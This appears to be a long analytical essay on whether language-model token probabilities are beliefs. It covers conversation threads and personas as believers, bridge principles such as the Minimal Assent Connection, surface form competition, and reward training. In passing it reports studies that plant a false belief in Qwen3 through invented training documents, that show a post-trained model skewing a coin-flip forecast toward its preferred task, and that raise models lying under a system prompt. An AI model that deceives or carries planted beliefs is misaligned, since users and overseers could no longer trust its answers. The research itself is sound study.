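If a token probability did express a belief, something would have to hold that belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that the network does not. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that a model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would describe it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may process successive messages of one conversation on servers in different states, and each server handles many conversations at once.

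Chalmers settles on the conversation thread as the interlocutor when someone talks to a language model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of running instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread has what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs.

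Beckmann and Butlin prefer a narrower candidate called the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation, wherever the hardware is. The two views differ when a service switches models partway through a conversation. The new model cannot use the intermediate results that the old one stored while reading, so it has to process the whole transcript itself. Those results can include plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model taking over mid-line might plan to end on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models involves two minds, one after the other.

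Switching models mid-conversation also produces two sets of probabilities for everything the user has written, one from each model. If these probabilities were credences, someone who identifies the believer with the thread would have to accept that it changed its mind about every sentence without new evidence. On the virtual-instance view, there would be two believers with different credences. Whichever view is right, a prediction of the user's words is not a belief about what those words describe.

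#### Characters as believers

The other kind of candidate is a character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that can recur across conversations, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. They propose that a mind could be either the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active or the machinery in a model that produces that persona in any conversation. They argue that neither option is easy to dismiss, but they don't choose between these two and the virtual instance. Keeling and Street (2026) describe the opposite position, illusionism, which holds that the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states.

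Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the persona has any part in reading a user's messages. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that gradually leads the model to claim to be conscious, and measured activity along a direction in the network that tracks how closely the model resembles the default assistant. In one run, they held this activity near the assistant end only while the model generated its replies. Compared with an unmodified run, the activity differed sharply during the replies but was nearly identical during the user's messages. The researchers suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user while it reads. On one interpretation, they write, "the persona speaks but the model listens".

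If that is right, the probabilities over a user's message do not come from the Assistant, and a low probability is not direct evidence that the Assistant disagrees. Beckmann and Butlin favour a different interpretation, in which the persona persists through the user's turn because the model is ready to return to it. In a second experiment, they edited the stored results from the Assistant's earlier turns, and the model's answer to "who are you?" changed from "ghost in the machine" to "language model" in all ten trials. Readiness to return explains how a persona could survive the user's turn, but it doesn't make the persona the source of the predictions during that turn. The reading experiment covers only one model, one conversation and one direction, so the Assistant's beliefs might still affect those predictions in some other way.

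*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the network writes. Its authors consider it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character but risky to attribute them to the network. A user is another character in the same dialogue. The simplest version of this account implies that the probabilities the network assigns to a user's message are its forecast of what that character will write, and that the Assistant's beliefs show only in the Assistant's turn.

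Their own evidence complicates this. They wrote a user message that proposed flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, and ended it just after "it came up". In one case, heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant planning a mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers tried 50 versions and swapped the meanings of heads and tails to cancel any general bias towards "heads". The model gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

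Post-training had therefore shifted the forecast of a user's words toward the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues mention several explanations. The network might have acquired the preferences itself, it might predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits might show up in every character the network writes. Whichever is right, a post-trained model's probabilities over a user's message are not purely a forecast of what users will write. They aren't a clean measure of the Assistant's beliefs either, since an 88% credence about a coin flip would be wishful thinking.

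### Separating the author from the world

The formula suggests a test, which is to keep the claim fixed, change the supposed author, and see whether the probability changes. If "faked" is likely after "A conspiracy theorist writes:" and unlikely after "A historian writes:", the difference reflects what the model associates with the two authors. The historian's figure is a prediction about historians, so it matches the model's own belief about the Moon only if the model represents historians as right. The comparison of factual and non-factual introductions by Srey and colleagues relies on something similar to treating the historian's figure as the model's own view.

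*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the model on about 20,000 invented documents saying that Qwen3 mistakenly believes a particular claim. They then asked the model about that claim under different system prompts, some of which identified the model as Qwen3 and one as Claude. If the model were only predicting what the named speaker would say, it would make Qwen3's mistake only when the prompt called it Qwen3.

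The results were mixed. For several obscure and harmless claims about biochemistry, the model asserted the falsehood more often when the prompt named Qwen3, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3. With these prompts, it asserted falsehoods much less often if they could hurt someone, such as a false statement about when a toxic gas forms. When the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model reported that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not itself assert the falsehood. It repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often with the Claude prompt as with the Qwen3 prompts.

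The researchers call this a negative result overall and think the model is mostly well described as just Qwen3. They also note that when a system prompt names the model, the model may take this as an instruction to play a part. They tested answers the model generates, so their results don't show how it scores claims in a user's message.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) varied the character the model played and used truth probes, which are classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity. The statements were in the user's turn, and some were false claims that a historical figure would have accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. After training to answer in character, Llama 3.3 70B played the part convincingly,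 but these claims' scores rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

This looks like the separation one would want, but the model was playing Darwin while the statements belonged to a user, and a forecast of the user need not change when the Assistant adopts a character. Sturgeon and colleagues partly answer this worry, since placing the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change their results. They acknowledge that the probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model represents it as true. Consistent with that concern, the claims from the figures' own eras scored 0.43 after training, well above the average falsehood, before any role-play began, possibly because many people once wrote them in earnest.

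#### Neutral contexts

Another approach is to remove the clues about the author and score the claim on its own, but the prediction still depends on what kind of author the model infers. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued it as a line in the metadata of a programming notebook. Without context, the score reflects the model's default predictions, which may be an odd mixture of sources.

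Researchers could instead look for an internal measure of truth that ignores context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a measure hard to obtain in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, and made sure it still worked when a prompt announced "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start, the model represented the denial that it has subjective experiences as more factual than the claim that it does, but by the end this had reversed. The same thing happened with a conversation about chakras. Gemma had written neither conversation. The effect was much weaker for a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction.

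Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Congdon objects that if a single prompt can invert quasi-beliefs, they are only predictions that depend on context. This objection is therefore more convincing for a model's claims about its own consciousness than for its answer to whether sound travels through a vacuum. Neutral contexts may be adequate for inferring a model's beliefs about settled facts. For disputed claims, these results don't establish whether the model changed its view of the world or its view of whose text it was continuing.

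#### Averaging over contexts

A researcher might score the claim after many different introductions and average the scores, hoping that the writers' peculiarities cancel out. The average depends on how much weight each introduction gets. If the weights match how often each introduction occurs in human text, the average is the claim's overall frequency in that text. In the invented example, a corpus with 5% conspiracy writers gives 0.0345 again. Equal weights for the two kinds of writer give 0.255, but neither figure is a credence about the Moon.

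Giving more weight to reliable authors would help, but if the researcher decides who is reliable, the average partly reflects the researcher's opinion. Using the model's own judgment instead would require finding out which authors it treats as reliable, which is as hard as finding out what it believes.

How much a claim's probability varies across contexts may be more informative than its mean probability. If the claim stays likely whoever is supposed to be writing, its probability depends less on which author the model infers. The claim could still be a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

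## Turning token probabilities into a degree of belief

The probability a model assigns to a claim that someone else wrote depends on the claim's wording, popularity and likely author. Researchers who want the model's credence therefore often put the claim into a question and score the possible answers. They might ask "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and look up the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Every claim then gets its score from the same few answer words, so a rare name or a clumsy phrase in the claim matters less.

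A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, so a researcher can't read it directly from the probability a model assigns to a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that good calibration for tokens implies nothing about calibration for assertions. The researcher therefore needs a bridge principle, a rule that converts token probabilities into a credence.

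Keeling and Street argue that most researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally. Many of these researchers want to train honest models, and a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. A bridge principle for training honest models therefore has to recover what the model itself believes, which is harder than producing a useful number.

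### Three bridge principles

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to its possible replies to the question about Fincher. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other assents, such as "Sure" | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| Other denials, such as "Never" | 0.05 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

Keeling and Street consider three principles, each a repair of the one before. Under the simple bridge principle, the credence is the probability of "Yes", here 0.55. They reject it because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, and nothing justifies counting only one of them. (Even "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens.)

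The additive bridge principle sums over the whole set $C_{\text{Yes}}$ of tokens that mean the same as "Yes", given the question $s_X$ about a proposition $X$:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.60 for assent. The denials add up to 0.20, so assent and denial together come to only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 goes to other replies, since a model always gives some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke".

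The normalised bridge principle leaves the other replies out and divides the assents by the assents and denials together:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

The result is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Keeling and Street reject this principle too, because of replies like "probably".

### The Minimal Assent Connection

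Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend almost the same ratio. They call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. The question always has the form "Is it the case that *p*?", and the credence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that assent to *p*, and $ds(p)$ is the total for all replies that dissent from it. Replies can be longer than one token, so "I couldn't agree more" counts as assent. If the invented distribution followed their question, the credence would again be 0.75.

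Hofweber and colleagues divide by the combined probability of assent and dissent because a model can avoid the question. It might reply that, as an AI language model, it cannot address such issues, which has no bearing on how strongly it believes *p*. A researcher could prevent this by telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no", or by blocking all other tokens. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because either step changes the text or the model, and they want a definition that applies to any language model as it is.

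For practical work they suggest the Yes-No approximation, which uses only those two words. In the example it gives 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive | 0.55 + 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Normalised, or Minimal Assent Connection | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Yes-No approximation | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.79 |

The same model, asked the same question, could count as barely inclined to believe the claim or as fairly confident of it.

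Listing the assents takes some care. If the list has both "Yes" and "Yes, he did", the sum counts some probability twice, because every reply that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one. The first token can also be misleading, since a reply that begins with "No" may continue "No doubt about it". Keeling and Street add that if longer replies are allowed, there are infinitely many ways to affirm a claim. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their lists involve debatable choices and that what counts as assent might depend on the topic. They don't think this is a serious problem, since one could write a separate list for each proposition.

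### Hedged answers

The normalised principle drops "triangle" because it expresses no attitude to the claim. But "probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express attitudes, and Keeling and Street argue that anyone who keeps "Yes" because of its meaning must keep "probably" for the same reason. Including "probably" introduces two quantities, the 12% chance that the model says it and the degree of confidence the word conveys, and they see no obvious way to combine them.

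Each way of turning token probabilities into a degree of belief needs an assumption that the probabilities don't supply. A researcher could count "Probably" as plain assent, or treat it as a credence of, say, 0.7 and average it with the other replies, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. The table compares these choices for the model above and for a second invented model that says "Probably" 96% of the time, "Yes" 3% and "No" 1%.

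| Treatment of "probably" | First model | Model that nearly always hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Count it as assent | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Count it as a credence of 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The choice hardly matters for the first model but matters a great deal for the second. If we leave the hedge out, the second model's credence depends entirely on the 4% of replies in which it doesn't hedge.

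Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges on principle when calculating a model's credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that *p*" as "*p*, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half is assent and the second comments on the speaker's own state. A rational speaker says "I am certain" only when their credence is very high, so researchers can test whether a model's hedges match its credences. If they also used hedges to calculate those credences, the two would match partly by definition, and the test would lose much of its value.

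This is a good reason to keep hedges out of the definition, but it is less convincing for "probably" than for "I am quite sure". Someone who says "probably" has not asserted *p*, so there is no plain assent to separate from the comment. Excluding hedges also means calculating the second model's credence from its rarest replies, even though almost all its replies may be hedges that express its uncertainty accurately.

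### Paraphrased questions

Models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Keeling and Street object that any rule based on one wording chooses that wording arbitrarily. The Minimal Assent Connection uses "Is it the case that", which makes the credence well defined but doesn't explain why that phrase should reveal it. Averaging over many paraphrases would avoid the arbitrary choice, but Keeling and Street reply that one would still need a reason to think the average tracks the model's credence.

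One answer is to treat a model's credence as a hidden quantity that each response measures with some error, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. People also give inconsistent answers when someone rephrases a question, and psychologists don't usually conclude that they have no opinions. Smolin and Wilder asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Some questions called for a probability or a rating, and others called for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

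Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one number $z$ between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, their statistical model is

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \, \text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \ln \frac{z}{1-z}$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ give each question its own bias and its own sensitivity to $z$. Two questions can therefore produce different numbers and still reflect the same $z$, just as two badly adjusted thermometers can respond to the same temperature.

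For the most capable models, a value of $z$ inferred from one set of responses predicted the others well, putting between 80% and 95% of comparisons in the right order, where guessing would get half. Weaker models did much worse. This answers the paraphrase objection only for models whose responses can be predicted from one another in this way, and only if one accepts that a number that predicts responses is a belief. The approach also gives up the idea behind all the bridge principles, that the credence can be read directly from one distribution over answers. Smolin and Wilder worked from the models' responses, not from token probabilities, and found that the probabilities models state in words were relatively good measurements of $z$.

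### Temperature and sampling

Temperature changes the probabilities without changing the model. Each token's raw score $x_k$ is divided by the temperature $T$ before the normalising step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k / T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i / T}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The odds of "Yes" against "No" at temperature $T$ are therefore the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. In the invented example, the odds at temperature 1 are 0.55 / 0.15, or about 3.7. The Yes-No approximation gives 0.79 at a temperature of 1, 0.93 at 0.5 and 0.66 at 2, so a user could make the model look more confident by lowering the temperature.

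Sampling rules can have an even larger effect. Top-*p* sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability passes a threshold. In the example, "Yes" alone would pass a threshold of 0.5, so the software would draw "Yes" every time. A researcher who estimated the credence by counting answers would then get 1.

Keeling and Street reply to this objection that the temperature developers use in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because training adjusts the model's parameters to make good predictions at that setting. A top-*p* threshold of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Researchers who can read the probabilities before any reshaping can ignore both settings. But removing these distortions doesn't explain why a model's credences should show up in the distribution of its answers, and Keeling and Street note that nobody has given a positive account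 of this.

### When wordings compete

Synonyms are a much worse problem for questions with open answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle", and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets only a little because few people use the phrase, so it can get a lower probability than a worse option with a more common name.

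Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Different wordings of one idea share a limited amount of probability, so an idea looks less likely than it should if it has many wordings or if the researcher has worded it unusually. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When the researcher writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, even though its knowledge of populations hasn't changed.

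One correction divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a generic phrase from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.0004 after the generic phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.00001. After the question, "Puddle" is twice as likely as "Whirlpool bath". But "Puddle" is only 10 times as likely after the question as after the generic phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" is 200 times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" ranks higher after the correction.

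The correction usually helped, though not always. These are some of the results for the largest version of GPT-3, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Highest probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 53.5 |
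| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 63.3 |

On HellaSwag, averaging the log-probability over each option's tokens scored 77.2%, far better than either method. The competition between strings comes from the way probability is divided among them, so it also affects models newer than GPT-3.

The corrected score is good for choosing between options, but it isn't a credence. It can be 200, as in the example, and rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the invented model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20 after a generic "Answer:". Dividing the probabilities it gave after the actual question, 0.55 and 0.15, by these gives 0.92 and 0.75. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give "Yes" 0.55, compared with 0.79 without the correction. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which figure is better. The lower one is fairer if the model favors "Yes" whatever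 the question, but the correction discards useful information if the model has learned that most questions of this kind have the answer "Yes".

#### Estimating the bridge from data

Researchers can also estimate how token probabilities map to degrees of belief by using examples where they know what the probability should be. In one case from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a model had to infer a hidden state from a description. The model's probabilities, rescaled over the permitted answers, put almost all the weight on state B, while a reference calculation that combined all five pieces of evidence with a prior gave most of the probability to state A. The model seems to have followed two literal cues for B in the description, normal funding and elevated volatility. The study fitted a correction on a separate set of examples to recover the reference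 probabilities from the model's. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) similarly treats token probabilities and the probabilities a model writes out as two separate measurements, without assuming that either is correct.

Fitting a correction makes the probabilities more useful for learning about the hidden state, but it doesn't show what the model believed. A model convinced of B and an undecided model that repeated the cues in the prompt could produce the same probabilities and get the same correction.

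### Scoring a text and asking about it

If token probabilities and answers to questions measure the same beliefs, they should largely agree. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two as measures of a model's knowledge of language. They used three Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family.

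| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose the more plausible last word | 395 pairs ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview") |
| Judge whether a sentence is good English | 735 pairs, one sentence at a time |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs, shown together |

In the direct method, Hu and Levy scored the text itself, for instance by checking whether "Every child has studied" was more probable than "Every child have studied". In the other method, they asked the model about the text, such as whether it was a good sentence of English, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This is close to the Yes-No approximation, but applied to grammar instead of facts.

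The direct method nearly always did best, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. In the first task, Hu and Levy asked models which word was most likely to come next in a sentence. The models gave different probabilities with and without the question, whereas a model that could report its own predictions perfectly would have given the same ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They compare string probabilities to what linguists call competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, and answers to performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion.

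The ranking of the two methods may not hold beyond English grammar. In a preliminary test in Chinese, one GPT-3.5 model chose the better of two sentences 60% of the time by the direct method and 80% when asked. Asking also did slightly better than scoring the claim itself in Srey and colleagues' tests of true and false statements.

#### Dice, coins and "revealed belief"

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for chance events, where the correct probabilities are known. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, in more than 500 settings. In one, the model is told that someone has cast a fair six-sided die, and the text ends with "The die lands on face". They called the model's distribution over the next number its "revealed belief". They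 also asked multiple-choice questions, such as how likely the die is to land on 2, and called the model's response its "stated answer".

For a single fair die, the models' stated answers were almost always right, but their distributions over the next number were uneven and usually favoured the first face. The base models' largest error in the probability of any face, averaged over dice of different sizes, was between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model. This error was larger after instruction tuning in eight of the 11 models. The base models' errors roughly doubled on average when the text mentioned an earlier roll and said it had no influence. Labels also affected the probabilities. Llama 3 70B gave "Left" a much higher probability than "Right" when the text described the two as equally likely.

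In harder cases, the results were often the opposite. The middle column of the table shows the largest error in the probability of any outcome, and the last column shows the probability that the model chose a wrong option. These are on different scales, so a larger number in the last column doesn't by itself mean a worse method.

| Event | Largest error, next-token distribution | Chance of a wrong stated answer |
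|---|---|---|
| Sum of two four-sided dice | 0.04–0.20 | At least 0.87 in 8 of 11 models |
| New roll after an unrelated roll of 1 | 0.12–0.25 | Below 0.03 in 6 models, 0.42–1.00 in the other 5 |
| Roll known to be even and above 2 | 0.02–0.40 | At least 0.95 in 10 of 11 models |

Mondal and colleagues write that the large models' stated errors stayed close to 0 for sums of dice, but their table lists errors of 0.96 or more for two dice. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far better at this sort of arithmetic.

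The study's title suggests that a model has conflicting beliefs if it states a probability of 1/6 but favours face 1. That follows only if the probability of the token "1" is the model's credence that the die lands on 1, a bridge principle that the study assumes without argument. Wagner and Abend treat models' lean towards "heads" as a bias in the text, and the lean towards face 1 may likewise reflect how people write about dice rather than a false belief about them. But when the text says that the roll was even, the models give odd numbers almost no probability, which fits both writers' habits and the facts.

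The study also cites evidence that the first token a model predicts in a multiple-choice test can differ greatly from the answer it goes on to write. Anyone who applies a bridge principle to first tokens alone should check for this mismatch.

### Where the answer stands

A model might also give answers that contradict its beliefs. Suppose a company's system prompt tells the model to deny that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The probability of "Yes" could fall from 0.55 to almost zero, and every bridge principle would imply that the model had lost its belief, although it had learned nothing about the film. Hofweber and colleagues' definition covers "revealed belief", meaning belief as it appears in a model's answers, and they acknowledge that it will not work for models that can lie. Calling an answer a lie requires some way to identify the model's belief apart from the text it produces, and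 they leave open whether there is one.

The difficulty arises even without deception. All of these rules ignore the model's probabilities for the words of the question "Is it the case that *p*?", which is supplied text. They use the probability of "Yes" at the point where the model itself would start to reply. For a base model, that probability is still a forecast of how the text will continue, perhaps with the reply of some imagined expert or quiz contestant. For an assistant, post-training has adjusted the probabilities at this point to produce good answers, so a probability of 0.55 means that the model would itself begin with "Yes" 55% of the time. That frequency may depend on how confident the model is, but also on whether its training rewarded plain answers, caution or agreement with the user. A model that was 75% sure of *p* and had learned to give its best guess might say "Yes" every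 time, and all of the rules would put its credence at 1.

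## Predicting a text and choosing one

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 as its reply to "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" will say "Yes" 55% of the time, as long as the software samples from the unaltered distribution. The probability is therefore a rule for acting as well as a prediction. A probability over supplied text, such as 0.002 for "Sofia" in a user's message, can be purely a prediction because it doesn't affect what the user writes.

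### What could prove a probability wrong

The earlier model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1. If people write the next word 1,000 times and choose "tea" only 500 times and "coffee" the other 500, the model's predictions were wrong. Its average surprisal is 1.204 nats, well above the 0.325 nats implied by its own probabilities.

Now suppose the software writes the word 1,000 times by drawing from the model's distribution. "Tea" appears about 900 times. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.1, "tea" would appear about 100 times, and the model would look just as accurate. The source of the text is now $p$ itself, so the divergence is zero and the average surprisal equals the entropy, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

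A model's own samples therefore can't test its predictions. The average surprisal of a short sample may differ from the expected value by chance, but a gap that persists in longer samples points to the software or its settings. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, "tea" would appear almost 99% of the time, and the average surprisal under the unaltered probabilities would fall to 0.13 nats.

What a model writes can still be false. If it replies that Sofia Coppola directed the film and the credits name someone else, the reply is wrong, but the model may still have correctly estimated how often it would give that reply. Its probabilities can therefore be perfectly calibrated as predictions of its own text even if they are badly calibrated as estimates of facts about films.

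### Training for reward

In reward training, developers score the responses a model generates and make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model's distribution over responses, $\pi$ the new distribution, $r(y)$ the average reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

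$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as $\beta \ln Z - \beta \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

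Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and "yes" is the right answer to 60% of them. The model is 60% sure of "yes" each time, and before reward training it says "yes" 60% of the time. Developers now give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so "yes" earns 0.6 on average and "no" earns 0.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of "yes" against "no" become

$$\frac{0.6 \times e^{0.6/0.05}}{0.4 \times e^{0.4/0.05}} = 1.5 \times e^{4} \approx 82$$

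The model now outputs "yes" about 98.8% of the time. It has no more information about any question than before, and its "yes" still has a 40% chance of being wrong. The penalty largely determines how far the probability of "yes" moves.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 64.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 98.8% |

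A researcher could work backwards to the 60%. If $c$ is the chance that "yes" is right, then

$$c = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{no})}\right]$$

With the figures above, this gives 0.5 + 0.025 × (4.405 − 0.405) = 0.6. The calculation requires the strength of the penalty, the starting model's odds and the exact reward rule, and it assumes that training reached the optimum. The final model's probabilities don't reveal any of these. A researcher who thought $\beta$ was 0.1 would get 0.7. If graders had also given an extra 0.1 for every "yes" because they liked agreement, a researcher who didn't know this would get 0.65.

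Even a correct calculation gives only how often "yes" earned the reward. That frequency equals the model's credence only if the model was already well calibrated, as the example assumes.

Some methods apply a similar rule to single tokens. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) estimates how much each token will contribute to success at a task, then moves the model's probabilities towards the exponential of that estimate. A token can then become likely because it is expected to help with the task, even if few people would have written it.

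#### Predicting a winner and playing to win

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, mention a theory called control as inference that uses this similarity. It treats choosing an action as working out what an agent probably did, given that it succeeded. One could therefore call the 98.8% a prediction about an imaginary body of text in which good answers are more common, though nobody could show it to be wrong, because nobody writes that text.

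Predicting what successful agents do can also lead to bad choices. In a game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to pick three diamonds, which always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later picks, and a player who starts with a diamond but later picks a heart always loses.

Suppose a model learns the game from players who pick at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because they seldom pick two more diamonds. Two thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart. If the software samples the first move of a winning game from the model and plays it, it will start with a heart two thirds of the time. That correctly predicts how random players' winning games start, but a heart is a poor choice for the model, because it would always follow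 a first diamond with two more.

Training the model again on its own games removes the mistake. It now wins every game it starts with a diamond, so diamonds open half of its wins. That share rises to two thirds and then four fifths in the next two rounds of training. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges to the best policy. The probability of a first diamond climbs from one third towards 1, although the rules of the game stay the same, because the model is now learning about its own play instead of another player's.

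### Learning from one's own actions

A word that someone else wrote can be evidence of what that person knew, unlike a word that the model drew at random. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains what goes wrong when a model treats the two alike.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't say what the expert knew beforehand. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. When the model sees the expert open box 1, it should apply Bayes' rule:

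$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

This is a sound inference, because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was.

Now the model has to choose a box. It gives each a probability of ½, and the software draws box 1. If the model treats this choice as another observation, it makes the same calculation and assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if the software had drawn that instead. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

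The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, written $do(a = 1)$. The draw did not depend on where the prize was, so the action's probability is the same for both values of $\theta$ and cancels out of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table shows the model's probability that the prize is in box 1 at each stage.

| What has happened | Own choice as observation | Own choice as intervention |
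|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | ½ | ½ |
| The model has chosen box 1 | 1 | ½ |
| The model has opened it and found the prize | 1 | 1 |
| The model has opened it and found the frog | Undefined | 0 |

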